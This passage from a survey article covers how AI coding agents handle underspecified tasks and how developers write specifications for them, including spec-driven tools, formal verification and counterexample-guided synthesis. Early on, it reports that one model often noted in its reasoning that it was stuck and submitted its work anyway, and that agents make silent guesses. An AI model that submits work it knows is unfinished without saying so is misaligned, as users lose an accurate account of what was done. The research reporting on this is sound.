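| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 5 | 89 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 9 | 91 | 39 |

The fall is so steep partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never complete by guessing, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 60 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13 per cent of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about, which is a fairer measure, ranged from 24 to 36 per cent on software tasks and from 14 to 61 per cent on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fall back on common solutions to software tasks,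 even when a task needs an unusual one.

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45 per cent of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Agents can find many more gaps when told to look for them. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed the goal or a condition from programming problems, or replaced a precise term with a vague one, and instructed agents to ask for clarification. Over a conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95 per cent of the missing conditions and Claude Opus 4.1 93 per cent, but the weakest model recovered only 39 per cent. The problems were small and self-contained, so a careful reader could spot most gaps in the text itself.

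That is often impossible in larger tasks. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will therefore miss many of the important ones. For example, it may not notice that the phrase "quick pit stops" needs clarifying until it searches the database for a definition and finds none.

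### Which questions are worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, so an agent also needs to know which ones matter. An earlier benchmark, Ambig-SWE, which *TOM-SWE* (2025) calls *Ambiguous SWE-bench*, used real bug reports rewritten as vague requests, with a simulated user to answer questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) later studied which missing details do the most harm.

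In one experiment, GPT-5 rewrote fault reports to leave out some kinds of information. Across 700 rewritten reports, the success rate of an agent that could not ask questions fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Error messages and other details of the failure appeared to matter most, followed by guidance on how to make the repair. Descriptions of the expected behaviour appeared to matter less, perhaps because the agent can use an error message to find the faulty part of the program. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

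The user must also be able to answer a question for it to be useful. The person who reported a fault can say which web address appeared in the error message, but probably not which internal logic failed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, more questions often didn't improve results or made them worse, because irrelevant answers cluttered the agent's instructions.

They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions, rewarding it for asking about details that matter and that users can supply. With CLARITI's questions, the agent repaired 36.8 per cent of the faults, as many as with GPT-5's questions and 88 per cent as many as it repaired with complete reports. CLARITI asked three questions per task on average, while GPT-5 asked about five. All the questions came before the coding began, so the training did not teach CLARITI when to interrupt the coding with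 a question.

Trinh and colleagues trained a model in that second skill. It received 0.3 points for each question aimed at a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. On tasks it had not seen, it asked about more gaps, wasted fewer questions and completed more of the work. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. They conclude that the model had learned to recognize uncertainty in general. The evidence is encouraging but not yet firm, because it comes from one model and 30 test tasks in each field.

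How an agent groups its questions also affects how many exchanges it needs. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT5-Coder tended to ask about related matters together, such as the data type and the sort order. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type, wait for the reply and only then ask about the order. Qwen2.5-Coder took an average of 2.4 exchanges to obtain a missing condition, compared with 1.5 for GPT5-Coder.

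### What a late answer costs

An agent that asks too late may already have built the wrong thing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it partway through, whether or not the agent had asked. It expressed the timing as a percentage of the actions the agent needed when it had full instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts when the missing information was the goal.

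| When the agent learned the goal | Tasks using online tools | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 83 |
| After 10% of the actions | 78 | 86 |
| After 30% | 50 | 81 |
| After 50% | 44 | 67 |
| After 70% | 39 | 81 |
| After 90% | 39 | 71 |
| Never | 40 | 46 |

In the tool tasks, a late answer did not help. Gulati and colleagues warn in their summary that information supplied after the midpoint does more harm than never asking, but this does not hold for their code-repair results. There, learning the goal even after 90 per cent of the actions raised success from 46 to 71 per cent, and late information about inputs and constraints also helped. These results come from only 21 combinations of task and model, so the dip at 50 per cent is probably chance, but the advantage over never learning the goal is too consistent to dismiss as chance.

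A likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code after a correction, while the tool tasks are short and usually have one right approach, so a wrong first step uses up much of the attempt. Delay still wastes work in code repair, where by the 90 per cent mark agents had taken about ten actions that a fully informed agent would not have needed.

On their own, agents do not ask questions early. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent of its sessions, first doing so 50 per cent of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

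### Delivering a draft and taking corrections

If late information is still useful in coding, an agent might skip clarifying questions and let the user correct a finished draft. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 websites. The agent received a vague request, such as one for a shopping site with a product list and a cart. A simulated user tried the result in a browser, compared it with a detailed description that the agent never saw, and reported what was wrong.

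After one round, agents working from the vague request scored 9 to 18 percentage points lower than they did with the detailed description. By the third round, every model had beaten its score with the detailed description. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, passed 68 per cent of the checks (weighted by difficulty) in one attempt with the full description. Starting from the vague request, it passed 56 per cent in the first round, 82 in the second, 89 in the third and all of them after eight rounds.

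This shows that a few rounds of good criticism can make up for a poor start, but not that a vague request is better than a detailed one, because the agents with the description had no chance to correct their work. The criticism was also much better than most users would give, since few test every feature of a site against a complete list of what they want after each revision. Even so, only 46 per cent of Sonnet's sites were correct in every respect after three rounds.

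Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, got a less favourable result with a more realistic simulated user. They converted 75 programming tasks into conversations and modelled the user on the most common type in a collection of real coding sessions, an experienced developer who writes short messages and fusses over details. This user starts with a vague request, reads the agent's code and reveals requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51 per cent of the tasks with complete instructions but 27 per cent in conversation. GPT 5.5 fell from 48 to 25 per cent, and its average cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

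Agents failed more often because they made coding errors or neglected stated requirements than because they did not know what the user wanted. According to a model's scores for each revision, the strongest agents eventually addressed more than 90 per cent of the goals. Raghavendra and colleagues used another model to classify the causes of 287 failed attempts. About a third were coding errors, and another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent had never carried out. Misunderstandings accounted for about 14 per cent. A further 12 per cent were requirements that the simulated user had failed to mention, for which the agent was not to blame.

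Differences between the two simulated users probably explain much of the contrast. The user in Wang and colleagues' experiment ran checks on the new version in each round, and so complained when a requirement had been forgotten. The user in the conversations could read the code but not run it, and earlier demands could be forgotten as the user moved on to new ones. An agent that keeps a written list of what the user has said, and checks each revision against it, would directly address the forgotten requirements but help less with the coding errors.

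All these experiments except the study with 15 programmers share a weakness, which is that they use simulated users. These users answer promptly and know the full requirements, which may not be true of real users. Other researchers are using records of real work to make simulated users more realistic. The simulated users in *SWE-Together* (2026) replay corrections from recorded sessions, and those in *SWE-DIVE* (2026) follow several behaviour patterns observed in such sessions.

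### Recognizing a misunderstanding

A silent guess is hard to see in the finished program because the program may run perfectly. The clearest sign is that the request allowed two different programs and the agent neither asked which one the user wanted nor reported its choice. Developers can test for this by giving the agent the same request several times. If the programs disagree on an ordinary input, at least some of them rest on a guess. If they agree, the agent may still have made the same guess every time. Among the database failures that Trinh and colleagues examined, the GPT models typically used the right tool with a wrong value. An agent would make the same kind of error if it invented its own limit for a quick pit stop.

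Needless questions are easier to notice, because the answer is already in the request, the user has no way of knowing it, or the question is so broad that the reply could not change the program. On the software tasks, only 26 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed a real gap. Users who receive many needless questions may stop reading any of them closely, including the useful ones.

When users approve examples or drafts without reading them, the process looks successful. This is normal in vibe coding, although Lahiri gives no measure of how common it has become. A user who approves every example within seconds, or never corrects a draft, may not be reading. Even users who do read can be swayed by the answer on the screen. In the missing-number task, everyone shown the correct answer, 0, accepted it, although half of those who had to work it out themselves wrote 3. Had TiCoder proposed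 3, some users might well have accepted that. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about. Skipping eliminates no programs, so it avoids the risk that a wrong answer removes the only correct one.

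## Writing the specification and choosing how precise to make it

A user's answers, accepted examples and corrections soon get lost in a long conversation unless a person or the agent writes them down. Whoever does so has to decide how exact to be. Exact wording takes more effort but lets a machine do more of the checking. The table shows six ways of specifying a function that sorts a shop's orders by date.

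| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Prose | Sort the orders by date. |
| Structured prose | The function MUST return the orders from earliest to latest. Orders with the same date MUST keep their original sequence. |
| Test | Given orders dated 3 May, 1 May and 2 May, the function returns them as 1 May, 2 May, 3 May. |
| Postcondition | No order in the result comes before one with an earlier date, and every order occurs as often in the result as in the input. |
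| Full formal specification | The postcondition in logic, with every other behaviour that matters: the function always finishes, changes no other data, and so on. |
| Special-purpose language | `SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY date` |

Prose takes almost no effort to write and can express anything, including why the user wants the function. But a machine has to interpret a prose specification before checking a program against it, and interpretations differ. "Sort the orders by date" leaves open whether the newest order comes first and what happens to an order without a date. Experts write ambiguous prose too. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* a common bug in programs based on Paxos, a protocol by which several computers agree on a value. The bug comes from an ambiguity in an explanation by Leslie Lamport, who invented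 the protocol. Lamport has warned that "Prose is not the way to precisely describe algorithms."

Structured prose adds fixed keywords and sentence patterns. One convention, borrowed from internet standards, uses MUST for an obligation and SHOULD for a recommendation. A practitioner interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* said their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Another pattern, "given, when, then", sets out a situation, an event and the expected result. Numbers also help. One project in the same study required queries to return results within 5 seconds on networks of up to 500 devices, so a tester can tell what to measure and which networks the requirement covers. Structured prose takes a little more care to write than ordinary prose. A simple tool can check its form, for instance that every scenario has all three parts, but not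 its meaning.

A computer can run tests, and engineers write them anyway, so they add little extra work. But each test covers only one case. A function that returned the same three orders whatever its input would pass the test in the table. Tests are more useful alongside prose, because comparing the two can reveal contradictions. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes whenwords, a software library that contains no code. Each user's agent builds it from a prose specification and a set of tests. A contributor noticed that the prose required rounding up in several situations where three of the tests rounded down.

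A postcondition covers every input. Its author has to work out what all correct results have in common, which is easy for sorting and hard for the layout of a web page. A program can then check the condition after each run and report any bad result, but if the function never finishes, there is no result to check. This postcondition also allows orders with the same date to appear in any sequence, which may not be what the shop wants.

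A full formal specification lets a prover establish in advance that the program meets it on every input. This takes a lot of work, as the seL4 team found, and the proof doesn't show whether the specification itself is right.

A special-purpose language reduces the effort by covering only one kind of problem, so that a tool can generate the program. The last row of the table is written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the database determines how to find and sort the orders. But someone first has to design such a language and build its generator, which is worthwhile only for problems that come up often, and users have to learn the language. Anything outside its subject needs another form of specification.

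### Verified parsers from internet standards

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) combined a language of this kind with AI agents and formal proof, and applied them to parsers, the parts of a program that check and read incoming data. Attackers often control that data, so a carelessly written parser is dangerous. In 2019, developers fixed an error that let the Linux kernel's parser for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, read outside the memory it was meant to use. The parser was nearly 20 years old at the time.

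Engineers usually write parsers by hand from RFCs, the documents that define internet standards in prose and diagrams. Microsoft's language 3D lets them describe the format instead. For example, `UINT32BE Version:4 { Version == 6 }` declares a four-bit field named Version and rejects any packet in which its value is not 6. A tool called EverParse turns the description into C code, with a proof that the code uses memory safely and accepts exactly the packets that the description allows. Engineers at Microsoft have used 3D for network protocols in the Windows 11 kernel, but writing about 5,000 lines of it took them 18 months. 3DGen gives much of that work to agents:

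1. One agent, with access to the RFC, explains the format to another, which has the manual for 3D and writes a description.
2. The 3D compiler checks the description for errors of syntax and type, and the agents repair them.
3. A test generator translates the description into logic and asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, for packets that the description accepts and packets that it rejects.
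4. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, labels each packet valid or malformed.
5. Wherever the description disagrees with a label, the agents revise the description.
6. EverParse generates the C code from a description that agrees with all the labels.

The solver can also compare two descriptions by searching for a packet that one accepts and the other rejects. If no such packet exists, the descriptions are equivalent. Unlike TiCoder's tests, this search covers every possible input, which is feasible because 3D is a small language.

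Fakhoury and colleagues tested agents running GPT-4 on 20 formats, with about 200 generated packets and five attempts for each. For nine formats, at least one attempt agreed with every label. The researchers examined the other 11 and concluded that incorrect labels had caused the failures, usually because Wireshark accepts packets that the RFC forbids. For instance, the RFC for the GRE format requires the version number to be zero, but Wireshark accepts other numbers, probably because a variant of GRE uses version 1. Two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, following the RFCs, and the agents then produced a passing description for each of the 20 formats.

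Some of these corrections required judgement. The RFC for RTP, a format for sending audio and video, gives its version as two but does not clearly tell receivers to reject packets with other versions. The agents consistently wrote a description that rejected them, Wireshark accepted them, and the researchers sided with the agents. That choice was reasonable, but someone at Microsoft had to make it, and EverParse would have produced an equally valid proof for the other answer.

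Experts had already described seven of the formats in 3D by hand. Two of the agents' descriptions were equivalent to the experts'. In three cases the handwritten description was wrong. One lacked a limit on a length, and two made a field too short. EverParse's maintainers accepted the corrections. For the remaining two formats, TCP and IPv4, the agents had omitted constraints because no test packet violated them. When the researchers generated new tests from the handwritten IPv4 description, the agents found the missing constraints and produced an equivalent description.

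GPT-4 made many syntax errors in a language it had hardly seen, which is weak evidence about current agents. The omitted constraints are more worrying because the resulting C code provably accepts every packet that the description allows, including those that a missing constraint would have excluded.

### How Spec Kit, Kiro and Tessl work

Most software has no language like 3D, and developers who write specifications for agents generally use Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 such specification files in 73,030 public projects on GitHub, almost all first added in 2025 or later. Many came from tools that lead the developer and the agent through a fixed series of documents.

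GitHub's Spec Kit starts from a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change. According to *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), the developer then gives the agent a series of commands: `/specify` expands a short request into a detailed specification, `/plan` adds a technical design, and `/tasks` divides the work into steps, which the agent carries out one at a time. The developer is supposed to review and correct each document before continuing. Amazon's Kiro produces a requirements document, then a design, then a list of tasks with the numbers of the requirements they serve. The requirements are written as user stories, short statements of what a kind of user wants and why, each with conditions in "given, when, then" form. In the version of Tessl available in September 2025, each specification corresponds to one code file. A comment at the top of that file warns against editing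 it, because developers are meant to change the specification and regenerate the code.

Böckeler tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl for *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. She distinguished three practices, which she calls spec-first (the specification is used once), spec-anchored (it is kept) and spec-as-source (it is edited instead of the code). She judged Kiro to be mostly spec-first. She also called Spec Kit spec-first because it opened a separate line of development for each specification, although GitHub spoke of living documents. Only Tessl explicitly aimed to be spec-anchored, and it was experimenting with spec-as-source. These classifications are already out of date. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Kiro now keeps one specification per feature and updates it, while Spec Kit's documentation has left the choice to each team since June 2026.

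Böckeler criticized the amount of text and how little control it gave her. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit created so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that she would rather have reviewed code. She thought she could have finished the feature by ordinary prompting in the time she spent on the documents. The agents also did not always follow the documents. During planning, Spec Kit's agent wrote notes on existing classes, but it later treated the notes as instructions and built the same classes again. Tessl produced different code each time Böckeler ran it on the same specification, and she had to keep adding detail to make the results more alike.

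Tessl reminded Böckeler of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate software from diagrams or special-purpose languages. It never caught on for business software because the models were awkward to work with and restricted what developers could build. But their strict format allowed tools to help authors write valid and consistent models. Tools can't give that help with Markdown, and language models are unpredictable, so she wondered whether spec-as-source might be as inflexible as model-driven development and also unreliable.

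### What the 2026 studies measured

Böckeler was reporting her own trials. Larger studies followed in 2026, but none of them establishes that spec-driven development improves software.

EPIC scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects for qualities such as clarity and completeness. In the top third of projects, 11.8 per cent of changes were bug fixes, compared with 20.4 per cent in the bottom third, and the typical project's code was 15 per cent less complex. Automated scans for bugs and security weaknesses gave mixed results. The better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 for the others. Having more contributors may explain both the better specifications and the better code, and EPIC presents the associations only as ideas to test.

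*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) does report an experiment, but on a narrower question. It added steps to Spec Kit's workflow in which the agent looks up facts in the existing code and checks each document against them. Over 128 runs, covering 32 features in five projects, these steps raised a language model's ratings of the results by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs to fix, they improved the score by 1.7 per cent, to 58.2. These gains are small and come from giving the agent better information about the code. The experiment did not compare working with a specification to working without one.

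One team, whose account Agarwal and colleagues found on Reddit, did make that comparison. Working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for a model's use) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote that it "couldn't prove it improved the code". This is one team's report, and most of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found agents more reliable with specifications. But the interviewees could not separate the effect of specifications from that of improvements in the models over the same period.

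Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mainly from developers working out their goals before delegating. To test this, they propose giving some agents a specification, withholding it from others after the developer has written it, and having a third group work without one being written. Until someone runs that experiment, the explanation is a guess, but it fits the way people use these tools. Agents draft most of the specifications, and most of the interviewed users who don't build such tools read them only in part or had another agent review them. A user who neither writes nor reads the specification can't use it to clarify their goals.

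### Whether a sufficiently detailed specification is code

Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog Haskell for all, thinks the idea of generating programs from specifications rests on a mistake. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (March 2026), Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to generate a working program reliably will be code, or something very like it.

The main example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that assigns work to coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for Symphony and invites readers to have an agent build the program from it in any programming language. Gonzalez shows that much of the specification is effectively code. It lists database fields with their types, gives formulas for how many agents may run at once, and includes a section of algorithms in pseudocode, which is code written for human readers. The specification is a sixth as long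 as the program OpenAI wrote from it in Elixir.

Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when prompted. The program then ran without error messages, but the agent it started made no progress on the simple test task of creating an empty code repository. Gonzalez concludes that even such a long specification was not detailed enough, and that adding detail would bring it even closer in size to the program.

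The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the evidence. One failed attempt by one agent cannot show whether the specification lacked something or the agent failed to follow it. Gonzalez also cites YAML, a widely used data format that most programs implement incorrectly even though its specification is very detailed and comes with tests. But there the programmers departed from a detailed document, which more detail would not necessarily prevent. By contrast, Monperrus's 926-word specification was enough for Claude Code to build a working coding agent. A coding agent is a familiar kind of program, though, so the model could supply from its training much of what the document left out.

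Gonzalez's point about Symphony's style applies to specifications in general. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to judge 1,000 specifications from well-established projects, and they estimate that 77.6 per cent contain implementation detail. Most of these name particular classes, functions, data structures or library versions. Users of OpenSpec and Spec Kit, the two most widely used tools, are explicitly told to leave such detail out. Developers said they add it when they doubt an agent can manage without it, or when the agent has no access to the information, such as how the company's internal systems communicate. Better models may make some of this detail unnecessary, but they will still need the facts about the company.

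Sorting shows what is wrong with the claim in its general form. Let *a* be a list of *n* numbers and *b* the result of sorting it. The specification is:

- *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1
- every value occurs as many times in *b* as in *a*

In other words, *b* is an ordered rearrangement of *a*. These two lines determine the correct result for every list of numbers, so adding detail would not make them more exact. A computer could even execute them by trying rearrangements until it found one in order. But 20 different numbers have 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) rearrangements, and at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, needs at most 69 comparisons. But it takes a page of code, and the sorting routines in standard libraries run to hundreds of lines. Nearly all the extra code is there to make the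 program fast.

*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* generalizes the point. A specification describes the result and leaves the method open, so it tends to be much shorter than the program when the program is long for the sake of speed. With SQL, for example, developers keep the query and the database works out a new execution plan when necessary. The database can also return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so it can use whichever method is fastest. Format descriptions in Microsoft's 3D are also much shorter than the C that EverParse generates from them. The description of ARP grows from 12 lines to 530 lines of C, and that of TFTP, which has one of the lowest ratios, grows from 43 to 304. A human programmer might write more compact C than EverParse does, but would still have to write out the checks that the tool generates.

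For some parts of Symphony, the specification can't be much shorter than the code. After a failed run, Symphony waits 10 seconds before trying again, then doubles the delay after each further failure, up to five minutes. If somebody needs exactly those delays, the specification has to contain the formula, which is also the code. The same is true of tax tables and the rules for calculating sick pay, because nobody could derive them from a shorter statement. But if any sensible delay would do, the specification can require Symphony to wait longer after each failure, up to five minutes, and leave the rest to the agent. So the claim holds where a program consists mainly of arbitrary details that somebody cares about, but not where a short condition determines which results are acceptable or where nobody minds how the details turn out.

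To find out which details matter, the SQL essay suggests that a company imagine its biggest competitor writing the program, free to deliver anything that meets the specification. For the sorting function, a malicious competitor would deliver the search through every rearrangement, and the company would realize it had to add a limit on running time. That limit is still far shorter to write than an algorithm. If the company would accept anything the competitor could deliver, it no longer matters that an agent writes different code each time, which is the behaviour that troubled Böckeler.

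This works less well for programs already in use. Users come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised, such as the sequence in which a program lists orders with the same date, and regenerating the code may change it. The essay's main answer is that undocumented features are bad, but that does not help a user whose spreadsheet stops working after the change.

Length aside, Gonzalez and the SQL essay take the same position on precision. Gonzalez quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued that instructing machines in ordinary language would not make people's work easier, because mathematics advanced only once it adopted exact symbols. The essay recommends abandoning natural language for the final specification and having a machine prove that the code meets it. Writing even the two short lines about sorting takes the same kind of exactness as programming.

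Brooker disagrees with Dijkstra. He argues that people have always specified programs in ordinary language, and that it works because they talk to each other. A programmer who hears "daily average" asks whether the customer wants the mean or the median. He thinks critics imagine a single step from a vague document to a perfect program, so they mistake each later correction for a failure rather than a normal part of the work. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, he adds that developers need not complete the specification before coding, and probably shouldn't. They revise it repeatedly, an agent updates the code to match, and only the parts that need exact notation use it. When Claude's version of Symphony had bugs, Gonzalez had Claude correct the code, whereas a developer following Brooker's approach would find the gap in the specification and fix it there.

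This is a good answer to the demand for completeness at the start, but it depends on somebody noticing each mistake. Brooker concedes that a wrong answer may not look wrong, and for results that matter he recommends returning to exact languages such as SQL or TLA+, a notation for specifying concurrent systems. He also works for the company that makes Kiro, and gives no figures for his claim that teams gain most when specifications let agents work alone for long periods. Monperrus cites a team of three to seven engineers that used OpenAI's Codex to build a million-line program in five months without writing any code by hand. The team treats its structured documents as the reference for how the system should work. The case shows that a small team can build a large program this way, but not how much the documents contributed.

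Gonzalez also objects that writing a specification used to make engineers think before they built, but a company that adopts specifications to save time will not allow time for thought. Gonzalez found parts of Symphony's specification incoherent and believes that an AI wrote it. Outsiders cannot tell how much thought went into a document, but the users who let agents draft their specifications and then read only parts of them work the way Gonzalez describes.

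### When there is no specification to write

All these writers assume that a precise specification exists and that someone willing to do the work can find it. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* disputes this for most software. Galois specializes in formal methods, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate their limits.

Galois distinguishes verification that is expensive from verification that is impossible. In its thought experiment, aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless people deliver a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Galois thinks humanity would probably manage it. Researchers have already verified another compiler, so the job would need enormous numbers of mathematicians and a great deal of money, but no new ideas. If the aliens instead demanded a verified web browser, nobody could begin, because nobody can state formally what a browser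 is supposed to do.

According to Galois, compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels are unusual because simple mathematics describes them well. They have a clear boundary with the rest of the world, their designers and users agree on what they should do, and the description changes little as the program evolves. Almost every famous success of formal verification, including seL4 and the parsers EverParse generates, comes from this group.

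Other systems have too many specifications, all of them partial. A client of Galois may describe a huge system in two slides or in 7,000 pages of requirements, and there will also be tests, user manuals and unwritten habits. These contradict one another. When Galois reports that a system departs from its documents, the client often replies that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed its mind six months ago. When Galois asks whether some unusual behaviour should be allowed, clients say they have never thought about it. They have not needed to, because informal documents can be useful to readers even when parts of them are wrong.

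PDF is hard to specify even though it has a carefully maintained public standard, an enormous number of sample documents and many programs that read it. People blame the PDF reader when a document will not open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files in its own way, and the same file can look different in two readers. Some differences come from the standard itself. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes an ambiguity in the standard's rules for placing images within a page, present since the first version in 1993, that causes some readers to display completely different content from the same document.

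Galois spent several years trying to formalize PDF in a research programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It built a new language for describing document formats and worked closely with the association that maintains the PDF standard. In large collections of PDF files, some clearly followed the standard and others were clearly malicious, but Galois could not classify the majority as good or bad. The resulting specification matches neither what existing PDF readers do nor what Galois thinks they should do.

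3DGen met the same problem on a small scale when Wireshark accepted packets that the RFCs ruled out, and could settle it by following the RFCs. But a PDF reader that strictly followed the standard would reject files that people open every day, and no one has the authority to make everyone accept that.

It is too strong to call all of these systems impossible to specify. Galois notes that even compilers and kernels became specifiable only after half a century of work on the necessary tools. Much of the difficulty with PDF comes from its history. By contrast, a company that controls both the program that writes its documents and the program that reads them can decide what counts as valid. Someone who asks an agent for a new program has the same control at first, but starts to lose it once other people's files and habits depend on the program.

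A specification can also be useful without being complete. Nobody can say exactly which files a PDF reader should accept, but everyone can agree that it must not corrupt memory while reading them. The Rust compiler guarantees this for any program that stays within the language's safe rules. Galois expects that when AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and small kernel and then get stuck on everything else. For those other systems, it recommends looking for forms of specification that, like tests, are useful as soon as someone writes them and don't require a team to agree first on what a PDF is.

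## Correcting the code automatically against a fixed specification

When a team trusts its specification, a machine can check the program against it and correct the code without human input. This is the most fully automated part of the loop. How well it works depends mainly on how much of the specification the machine can check.

### Guessing and correcting

The basic method is counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a proposer produces candidate programs and a checker looks for inputs on which a candidate violates the specification.

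1. Start with an empty list of examples.
2. The proposer finds a program that meets the specification on every input in the list.
3. The checker searches all possible inputs for one on which this program breaks the specification.
4. If the checker finds such a counterexample, add it to the list and return to step 2.
5. If the checker establishes that none exists, stop and deliver the program.

Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. Its result *r* must satisfy three conditions:

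- *r* ≥ *x*
- *r* ≥ *y*
- *r* = *x* or *r* = *y*

Without the third condition, a function that returned 100 for the inputs 3 and 5 would be acceptable. Suppose the proposer can use *x*, *y*, addition and "if … ≥ … then … else", and tries shorter programs first.

| Round | Program | Counterexample | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | return *x* | *x* = 0, *y* = 1 | Returns 0, which is less than *y* |
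| 2 | return *y* | *x* = 1, *y* = 0 | Returns 0, which is less than *x* |
| 3 | return *x* + *y* | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | Returns 2, which is neither *x* nor *y* |
| 4 | if *x* ≥ *y* then return *x*, else return *y* | None | None |

The third guess, *x* + *y*, gives the right answer, 1, for both examples collected so far. The next counterexample rules it out. No other sum fits all three examples, so the proposer moves on to programs with an "if".

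In the fourth round, the checker covers two cases. If *x* ≥ *y*, the program returns *x*, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise *y* is larger and the program returns *y*. All three conditions hold in both cases, so the loop stops. Three examples were enough to find the program, but only the last check shows that it works for every pair of numbers.

If the loop stops, its program meets the specification on every input, provided the checker covers every input. Some solvers and provers can do this, but a list of tests can't. The guarantee covers only the specification as written, which may be wrong.

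Whether the loop stops depends on the set of possible programs. Each counterexample rules out at least the program that produced it, so the proposer never repeats a program. If the set is finite, the loop either reaches a correct program or runs out of candidates, which proves that the set contains no correct program. If the set is infinite, as in the example, trying shorter programs first eventually finds a correct one if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end. The checker must also finish each time, which no checker can do for every program with loops. Even when success is certain, it may take too long, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

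### Deriving a program in small steps

The formal tradition of refinement avoids wrong guesses by transforming the specification into code, one provably correct step at a time. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, set out the rules. They write *r* : [*pre*, *post*] for the task of changing *r* so that, if *pre* is true at the start, *post* is true at the end. Two of the rules are enough to derive the function above:

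- Assignment: the code "set *r* to *E*" completes the task if *pre* implies *post* with *E* written in place of *r*.
- Alternation: an engineer may split the task into cases if *pre* guarantees that at least one case applies. Each case becomes a smaller task with its own condition added to *pre*.

The function starts as *r* : [true, *r* ≥ *x* and *r* ≥ *y* and (*r* = *x* or *r* = *y*)]. The engineer splits it into the cases *x* ≥ *y* and *x* < *y*, one of which always applies. In the first case, setting *r* to *x* turns the postcondition into *x* ≥ *x* and *x* ≥ *y* and (*x* = *x* or *x* = *y*), which follows from *x* ≥ *y*. Setting *r* to *y* completes the second case in the same way. This produces the program from round 4 and its proof, but the engineer had to think of the split.

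Loops are harder because the engineer has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and a variant, a whole number that shrinks on every pass without falling below zero. The variant ensures that the loop ends. Finding both by hand is slow, which is one reason engineers rarely derive large programs this way.

Cai and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 they had trained on the rules for much of this work. Their tool, LLM4PR, builds a prompt from the conditions the next step must satisfy, and the model chooses a rule and writes the code. Automated provers and the proof assistant Coq then check whether the conditions hold. The model can make bad suggestions, but those that fail the check do not become part of the program.

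Their square-root example shows what the checks add. Without the rules, GPT-4 searched for the square root of *N* between 0 and *N*, which fails when *N* is less than 1. The square root of 0.25, for example, is 0.5, outside that range. A safe upper limit is *N* + ¼, since (*N* + ¼)² − *N* equals (*N* − ¼)², which is never negative. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its limit was wrong for small numbers, it switched to another method that never finished for some inputs, such as 5, because rounding left it stuck at an estimate whose square was slightly too large. The rule for loops would have exposed this, because it requires a variant that shrinks on every pass, and there is none once the estimate stops changing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to write the formal specification at the start.

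### The same cycle in a coding agent

A coding agent also proposes a program, checks it and uses the result to write a better one. Li's university lecture *Iterative Refinement with Feedback* gives the usual stopping rule, under which the agent continues until the program satisfies the specification or a fixed number of attempts runs out. The checker determines what the agent learns from each attempt.

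| Checker | What the agent gets back | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | An error message and its place in the code | The program obeys the rules of the language |
| Tests | An input with the expected and actual results | The program is right on those inputs |
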